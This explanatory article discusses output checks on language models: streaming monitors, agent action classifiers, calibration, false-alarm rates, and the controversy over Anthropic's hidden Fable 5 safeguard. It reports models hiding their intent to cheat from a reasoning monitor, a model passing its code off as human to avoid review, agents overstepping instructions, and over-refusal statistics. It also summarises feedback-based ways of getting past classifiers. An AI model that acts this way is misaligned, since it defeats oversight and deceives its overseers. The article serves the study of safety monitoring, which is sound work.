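Checking in chunks can also speed up resampling while the whole answer is still hidden. If a check rejects a draft after two seconds, the replacement is ready at about 13 seconds instead of 22. Yu and colleagues found that their guard needed to read only 5 to 27% of an unsafe answer on average, depending on the test set, which saved 64 to 451 tokens per answer.

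A checker that works well on complete answers may raise many false alarms on unfinished ones. On StreamSafe, a test set that Yu and colleagues built, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 95.4% on complete answers, but when it read the answers piece by piece, it flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point. On four other sets, that share was 6% to 26%. SentGuard, which the researchers trained on unfinished answers, wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of safe answers across all five sets and caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences.

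### What a late stop leaves on the screen

The fastest method is to stream the answer immediately and let a monitor stop it. OpenAI warns that content that violates its policies "may briefly appear" in this mode. Microsoft gave a similar warning in November 2023 and offered the option only to customers it had approved. Microsoft's documentation now lists the option as open to all customers, though the default is still to buffer the answer and send it in chunks.

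Monitors usually decide quickly, but they can still recognise harm too late. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for several streaming guards, less than Llama-3-8B needed to write another token. The study's 8-billion-parameter guard stopped 92.6% of unsafe answers by the end of the unsafe sentence, stopped 2.5% after it and missed 4.9%. Because a stop at the end of that sentence still counts as on time, the user can already have most of the sentence on the screen.

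The harm from a late check depends on what the model is writing. If a model writes 40 tokens per second and the monitor reacts half a second late, about 20 extra tokens appear. A long set of harmful instructions would still stop near the beginning, but a leaked passcode could appear in full. AWS does not support masking sensitive information in its asynchronous mode, which sends text out before checking it. An application can delete the text from the screen afterwards, but the user may already have read or copied it.

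Published detection rates don't always account for harmful text that users see before a check flags it. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, estimate that their probe cut the success rate of a set of attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%. They counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point before the answer ended. This measure suits a service that holds back the whole answer, but if the service streams its answers, users could still see harmful text from some of the attacks counted as blocked.

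### Why actions have to wait for the check

An agent is a model that uses software tools, for example to edit files or run commands. A check on an agent's action has to finish before the action runs, because stopping the agent after it has deleted a database does not bring the data back.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check for its programming agent. Low-risk actions, such as reading files, are not checked. For other actions, a classifier first gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is unfavourable, the classifier reasons about the action before deciding. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous.

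| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| One-word verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With reasoning about flagged actions | 0.4% | 17% |

The false alarm rates come from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, and the miss rates come from only 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. The reasoning stage removed most false alarms but also cleared some dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to.

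When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user for input. A false alarm therefore usually causes one retry rather than ending the session.

### Calibrating a monitor that stops the answer

Any monitor that can stop an answer needs a threshold. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) show how to set one for a chosen error rate using conformal risk control (CRC). After each step of the answer, a separate verifier model scores the text so far, with higher scores for safer text. The CRC Monitor stops the answer the first time the score falls below the threshold λ.

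To choose λ, the operator collects n answers known to be good and counts how many each possible threshold would have stopped. The operator then takes the highest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where R(λ) is the share of these good answers that the monitor would have stopped and ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. A higher threshold catches more bad answers, which is why the operator takes the highest one allowed.

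The added 1/(n + 1) accounts for the calibration answers being a limited sample. With 100 good answers and a limit of 5%, the threshold can stop at most four of them, because (4 + 1)/101 is 4.95%. Stopping five would exceed the limit, even though five out of 100 is exactly 5%. The operator also needs a minimum number of calibration answers. Even if the threshold stops none of them, a 5% limit requires at least 19 and a 0.05% limit requires at least 1,999.

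The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version keeps the error rate below the limit with a chosen level of confidence, but it catches fewer bad answers and usually needs more data. The operator can limit misses instead of false alarms by calibrating on bad answers and taking the lowest threshold that meets the limit. Both guarantees assume that live answers resemble the calibration set, so a new type of attack can invalidate them.

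Schirmer and colleagues compared this monitor with e-valuator, a more complex method that trains a separate estimator for each step and uses the whole series of scores. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article about the study, gives approximate results for a false alarm limit of 20%.

| Test | Bad answers caught, CRC | Bad answers caught, e-valuator | Average point of alarm, CRC | Average point of alarm, e-valuator |
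|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the way through | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful answers, FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations, Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

On three of the four tests, a single score did about as well as the series of scores. One likely reason is that the verifier reads all the text so far, so its latest score already reflects the earlier steps. The series helped considerably on the fourth test, which used Llama Guard as the verifier. Its developers had not trained it to monitor unfinished conversations.

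Calibration can't make up for a weak score. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the probabilities that Mistral-7B had assigned to its own words, which took almost no extra compute to obtain. The share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50%. Both figures are for a false alarm limit of 30%, which would be far too high for most public services.

### How the computing cost grows

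Suppose an answer has 500 tokens, and writing a token takes five times as much compute as reading one. With a 1,000-token prompt, an unchecked answer takes 1,000 + 5 × 500 = 3,500 units of compute. The table shows how much different checks add for this prompt and for one ten times as long.

| Check | Added cost, 1,000-token prompt | Added cost, 10,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check with a one-word verdict | 43% | 84% |
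| Self-check with 500 tokens of reasoning | 114% | 104% |
| Ten further samples | 714% | 200% |
| Separate classifier, one twentieth of the generator's size | 2% | 4% |
| Linear probe | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |

The self-checks and the classifier process the prompt and the draft again, so the compute they need rises with the length of both. Ten samples can share one pass over the prompt, but the generator has to generate each answer in full, so the compute grows with the length of the answer and the number of samples. Comparing the samples takes additional compute. The probe figure uses the 377,000 operations per token that *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model. The model itself needs roughly 54 billion operations per token.

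More elaborate probes can also need little compute. The one built by Alfano and colleagues has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation. It checks whether Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, is helping with cyberattacks. With 64 simultaneous users, it reduced the tokens the system generated per second by only 0.6%. That figure doesn't account for the additional graphics processor that ran the probe.

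The probe was also more accurate than a much larger text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. When both were set to flag at most 5% of benign examples, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the text monitor caught 72.7%. The probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages, which probably helped. An operator without this much data may do better by combining a probe with a language model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that this combination typically matched the language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute.

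### Why most flags can be wrong

Bad answers are rare in ordinary traffic, so even an accurate checker can flag more good answers than bad ones. For example, if 100 of a million answers are bad, a checker that catches 95 of them will still be wrong in most of its flags if it also flags more than 95 of the 999,900 good answers.

| Share of good answers flagged | False alarms | All flags | Flags that are right |
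|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 595 | 16% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 3,895 | 2.4% |
| 5% | 49,995 | 50,090 | 0.2% |

Anthropic reported the two lower rates for its classifiers, and the highest is the limit Alfano and colleagues used. They set it using deliberately difficult benign examples, so the same threshold would probably flag a smaller share of everyday traffic.

The delay, compute and number of good answers blocked depend on what happens to flagged answers. If a person spends two minutes on each, 595 flags take about 20 hours and 3,895 take about 130. If the system blocks every flagged answer, 500 users lose a good answer at the lower flag rate and 3,800 at the higher. Resampling instead adds only about 0.4% to the number of drafts, even at the higher rate.

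Resampling doesn't help when the subject of a question triggers a false alarm, because the next draft will probably trigger one too. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam but 26% of those from an expert-level set. A classifier with a low average rate of false alarms can therefore still block chemists often. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection.

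### Several checkers in a row

When any one of several checkers can block an answer, their false alarms add up. If checker i wrongly flags a share f(i) of good answers and the errors are independent, the combined rate is

f = 1 − (1 − f(1)) × (1 − f(2)) × … × (1 − f(k)).

Five checkers that each block 1% of good answers would together block 4.9% if their errors were independent, but only 1% if they all flagged the same answers. To keep the combined rate below 0.5% with independent errors, the operator would have to set each checker to block only about 0.1% of good answers, so each would miss more bad ones.

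Using a single checker repeatedly has a similar effect. With a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, an agent has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm in 200 checked actions, if false alarms occur independently. Ending the session at every flag would therefore make long tasks impractical.

When two checkers must both object before the system blocks an answer, there are fewer false alarms, but a bad answer gets through if either checker misses it. This is why Claude Code's reasoning stage reduced false alarms and increased misses.

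### Setting the threshold for the stakes

A stricter threshold is worth using if the extra bad answers it stops would do more harm than the extra false alarms. Suppose it catches 95 bad answers per million answers instead of 80, but raises the false alarm rate from 0.05% to 0.38%. It then stops 15 more bad answers but flags about 3,300 more good ones, or 220 for each extra bad answer stopped.

Blocking 220 good answers to stop one bad one could easily be worthwhile if the bad answer gives detailed help with a chemical weapon, but not if it is a tasteless verse from a service that writes birthday poems. If the system resamples instead of blocking, it only has to generate 220 extra drafts, so the stricter threshold makes sense at much lower stakes.

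Passing every doubtful case to a person can make that person a worse checker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and approved or rejected its actions. In each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

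They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But in ordinary use, people also approve 97% of requests to run a single action, while they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That review is more likely to work if false alarms from the automatic check have not already worn the user out.

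## Whether filtering repairs a fault or hides it

An output check can be cheap and accurate and still leave the cause of the bad drafts in place. Critics of filtering argue that it hides faults instead of repairing them, and the argument has four premises:

- Rejecting a draft does not change the model that wrote it.
- Users and evaluators see only the drafts that passed.
- When fewer failures are visible, developers have less reason to look for the cause.
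- The fault returns wherever the check is absent.

### The generator stays the same

Blocking and resampling don't change a model's parameters, so the next draft from the same prompt is as likely to be bad as the last one. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners in June 2026, and both have the same parameters, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 has additional classifiers that keep it from answering many questions about hacking and biology, but the model still contains that knowledge.

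Anthropic deliberately left the model's skill at finding software flaws in place and restricted it with classifiers. The skill is useful to someone who secures a hospital's network, and Anthropic can switch the classifiers off for that person and leave them on for everyone else. Training the skill out of the model would have removed it for everyone. The objection that filtering hides a fault is more serious for outputs that nobody wants, such as an invented refund rule.

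### Where the check is missing

Anyone who reaches the model without the check also gets the fault. Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model's parameters.

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. The company dealt with this largely by changing the system prompt on Claude.ai, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and said it was working on the problem in training for future models. Like an output check, a system prompt only affects the products that use it. Developers who build their own products on the model write their own system prompts, so they don't automatically get the correction.

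### Who sees the rejected drafts

Users see only the outputs that pass the filter, but evaluators can see more if the developer lets them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests for forbidden content that the company ran on the model without its surrounding safeguards, to find out whether the model's own behaviour was good enough. Anthropic chooses whether to run Mythos 5 or Fable 5 for each test, and states which one it used.

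Safeguards can change a model's benchmark score considerably. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% without them and Fable 5 scored 84.3% with them. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, the safeguards intervened and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished the task. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% by itself, so someone who saw only the filtered score would think the new model was hardly better than the old one. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software bugs, the safeguards made almost no difference (80.3% without them and 80% with them).

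Outside testers often can't access the unfiltered model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing affected by the safeguards. The unfiltered score is for a model the public can't use, and the filtered score can change whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier. Publishing both would let readers distinguish the model's ability from the filter's effect.

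### Whether fewer complaints mean fewer repairs

The evidence on whether filtering weakens the pressure on companies to repair their models consists of individual cases. In one case against the claim, OpenAI's earlier models needed extra instructions to stop them from overwriting users' changes while they worked on files, and the company then trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid this without those instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of them, scored slightly below its predecessor at avoiding overwrites and equalled it at finishing difficult tasks without causing any. Having a workaround evidently did not stop OpenAI from working on the model itself.

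OpenAI could do this because it trains the model and tests it for this fault. An airline that rents a chatbot does neither. If a filter stops most of the false refund promises, the airline may never learn that its prompt contains an outdated policy, which it could have corrected in an afternoon. The premise is most plausible for operators like the airline, who learn about faults mainly from customers.

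### Why the surviving errors are harder to notice

Checking changes both the number and the kind of errors that reach readers. Suppose 800 drafts have obvious errors and 200 have convincing ones. The checker passes 1% of the first group and half of the second. Readers notice 90% of the obvious errors they see, but only 20% of the convincing ones.

| | Without the check | With the check | Reduction |
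|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers that reach readers | 1,000 | 108 | 89% |
| Errors that readers notice | 760 | 27 | 96% |
| Errors that readers do not notice | 240 | 81 | 66% |

The check is worth having because fewer errors of both kinds reach readers. But three quarters of the errors that remain go unnoticed, compared with a quarter before. An operator who judged the check by complaints would conclude that it had removed 96% of errors, although the errors readers are likely to act on, as Moffatt acted on Air Canada's refund advice, fell by only two thirds.

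Watts and Sokol found signs of this selection in their passcode experiment but not in their mathematics experiment. The mathematics checker received a final answer without any reasoning, so it may have rated one wrong number about as plausible as another.

Errors that get past a checker are harder for people to notice only if people and the checker tend to overlook the same things. They do for omissions. In the study by Park and colleagues, both readers and models found omissions harder to spot than contradictions. By contrast, a rule that searches for forbidden words will pass a page of gibberish, which every reader will notice.

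### Protection without a repair

Retraining a model can take months, but an operator can add a rule to a filter or change its threshold the same day. In the meantime, the filter protects people who would otherwise receive the bad answers. This is a good reason to install a filter even if it hides the fault, provided somebody is working on the repair.

Sometimes there is no single cause to repair. A random lapse can come from an unlucky draw of tokens, and the next one may have nothing in common with it. Similarly, stray radiation occasionally flips a bit in computer memory, error-correcting memory restores it, and no engineer investigates a single flipped bit. But many machines also count the corrections, because a rising count can mean that a chip is failing. An operator who resamples can likewise count rejected drafts, which record failures that never reached users, and check whether a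 rising count points to an underlying fault.

Such a record can reveal a new fault long before complaints do. Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers a day, and an update raises the number of bad drafts from 50 to 70 a day. The checker catches 90% of them and also rejects 50 good drafts a day. Rejections would rise from 665 a week to about 790, too large an increase to be chance. Users would see seven bad answers a day instead of five. If one in 20 bad answers led to a complaint, the operator would receive about two complaints a week before and after the update.

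### What the operator has to record

A service that allows five drafts per request should log how often the first one fails, because the share of requests that end without an answer can stay near zero even when the model fails much more often. If the failure rate per draft rises from 2% to 20% and drafts fail independently, that share rises from practically zero to 0.03%.

A change in the rejection rate can also come from the checker. If r is the share of drafts that the checker rejects, P the share of rejected drafts that are really bad, and M the share of passed drafts that are bad, the generator's true failure rate is

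b = rP + (1 − r)M.

Suppose a checker rejects 2% of drafts, and 40% of the rejected drafts and 0.3% of the passed ones are bad. Then 1.09% of all drafts are bad. Now suppose the operator makes the checker stricter, so that it rejects 4% of drafts, and 24% of the rejected drafts and 0.14% of the passed ones are bad. Rejections have doubled, but still 1.09% of all drafts are bad. To estimate the share of bad drafts in each group, people have to label a sample of rejected drafts and a sample of passed ones. The sample of passed drafts has to be large, because at 0.3% a thousand of them would contain only about three bad ones. It is still necessary, because a log of rejections doesn't include the bad drafts that the checker passed.

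The operator should also test the generator regularly with the check switched off. OpenAI does this on something close to real traffic before releasing a model. It takes past conversations from users who allow this use of their data, has the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and uses software to label the new replies. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy, that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. These forecasts cover replies before any filtering, so even a perfect filter would not have hidden the increase in sexual content.

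The simulation left out conversations with images, and OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare faults. To check the simulation, OpenAI reproduced GPT-5.5's behaviour on GPT-5.5's own traffic. The simulated rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones, though the error was larger for the rarest categories. The 40% difference in sexual content is therefore not far above the typical error. However, OpenAI found the difference statistically significant, and expects some of the error to cancel out because it simulated both models.

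Keeping a log of rejected drafts creates a privacy risk, because the drafts may contain leaked passcodes and private medical questions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that the company would keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, including that of business customers. The company uses the data to detect new attacks and reduce false alarms, and promises not to train new Claude models on it. The log can therefore help repair the filter, but it does not supply training examples for the generator.

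### Training on rejected drafts

Where developers are allowed to train on rejected drafts, they can use them to repair the model as well as filter its outputs. Resampling often produces both a rejected and an accepted draft for the same prompt, and the accepted draft is correct, or at least better. The developer can train the model to prefer the accepted draft, or train it further on accepted drafts alone.

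Whether training a model on the drafts that pass a check repairs the fault depends on the checker. Suppose that after each round of training, the model exactly reproduces the mix of drafts that passed. Like a single check, each round then multiplies the odds of a particular kind of bad draft, relative to good drafts, by the checker's approval rate for that kind divided by its approval rate for good drafts.

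If the checker approves 80% of good drafts and 10% of drafts with a certain fault, the ratio is 0.125, and one round reduces the fault from 1% of drafts to 0.13%. But if it approves 95% of drafts with another fault, such as a confident answer with no basis, the ratio is 1.19, and that fault grows from 1% of drafts to 5% after ten rounds and 24% after twenty. Over those twenty rounds, the share of drafts that the checker rejects falls from about 20% to 16%, so the operator's figures improve while the answers get worse. Real training doesn't copy the accepted drafts this exactly, but it changes the model in the same direction.

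Experimental evidence indicates that models can learn to satisfy a checker. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model in training whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. After enough of this training, the model often still cheated but no longer wrote down its intention to do so. The monitor read the model's reasoning rather than finished answers for users, so the experiment does not show how often the same thing would happen when a checker rejects draft answers.

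Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 often reasons about being graded, sometimes without saying so, and that this awareness increased during training. It also describes a case where the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Both findings are reasons to suspect that a lower rejection rate may not mean better drafts, though neither proves that training against a checker caused the behavior.

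False alarms are another danger. In the earlier example with a 0.05% false alarm rate, only 16% of the rejected answers were bad. Training a model to avoid all the rejected answers would mostly teach it to avoid good ones, and a chemistry student might then get refusals from the model as well as from the filter. People should therefore label the rejected drafts before anyone trains on them. A second checker also helps if it is kept out of training and used only for measurement. If the rejection rate falls for the first checker but not for the second, the model has probably just learned to pass the first checker.

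### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

The public argument about concealment in 2026 was mostly about a safeguard that made answers worse. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner, and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. More than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8.

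A fourth safeguard appeared only in the 319-page system card, not in the launch announcement. It applied to requests for help with work on the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them or designing chips for them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and the user would not be told. Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's activations in a chosen direction), and fine-tuning a small part of the model. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker.

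These safeguards act on requests, before a complete draft exists. When a check on responses rejects a draft, the operator can log and examine it. The hidden safeguard left only the weakened answer, and the user had no better one to compare it with. Anthropic also checks responses, and its *Handle streaming refusals* explains how developers can recognise when a classifier has stopped an answer midway.

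*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the reaction to the limits. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, suggested the limits would hold back medical research that involves AI.

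*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) applies the masking argument to this case. Users' complaints about false alarms had helped Anthropic make its earlier classifiers more precise, but users cannot complain about false alarms they don't know about, so the company loses that information and much of the incentive to improve. The safeguard could also expand without anyone outside the company noticing. Safety researchers whose work resembles model development told the essay's author that they were hesitant to use Fable 5 because they could not tell whether the safeguard would affect them.

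Within about a day, Anthropic apologised, said "We made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the safeguard visible. By 11 June, the system card described a switch to an Opus model instead. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can have a narrower target and cause very few false alarms. Anthropic also warned that users might now see more false alarms.

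Hiding a safeguard can make it harder to defeat. If a notice appears whenever a classifier flags a prompt, an attacker can keep changing the prompt until the notice disappears. The essay on silent safeguards cites a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that uses this kind of feedback to defeat Anthropic's classifiers. A slightly worse answer without a notice gives an attacker much less feedback. But the essay also raises the question of why, if silence is safer, Anthropic didn't use it against cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater.

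Changing a model while it writes can also create new faults. Anthropic says early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in Mythos 5. The version it launched did not increase those signs.

### False alarms after the reversal

Fable 5 had been available for three days when Anthropic suspended access on 12 June to comply with US export controls. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026). The restored model had a new classifier, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

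Complaints continued through the summer. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. One reader of the essay on silent safeguards had asked Fable 5 to check the mathematics in a machine learning paper and received an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The reader thought the answer was good and would not have known about the switch without the notice.

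In August, Anthropic changed the biology classifiers and reported about 85% fewer switches on biology questions. In September, it said some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. These reductions would fit the idea that visible false alarms lead to repairs, but Anthropic had planned to narrow the classifiers from the start and also had its own logs to work from.

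The later figures also bear on the claim that visible safeguards need more false alarms. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology, distillation and work on advanced language models among the categories with the lowest false alarm rates as of September 2026. The page gives no rates, so it can't show whether the visible safeguard is as precise as the hidden one was supposed to be. But the additional false alarms seem to have resulted at least partly from the quick release.

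According to the same page, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, now switch visibly in all four areas. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. The classifiers read everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never wrote can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays with the Opus model until the user changes it back, and the original request may trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation.

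Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar arrangement for Opus 5 and 5.5, except that the classifiers block some requests outright. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models, and users whose harmless requests are blocked can switch to a less capable model themselves and retry.
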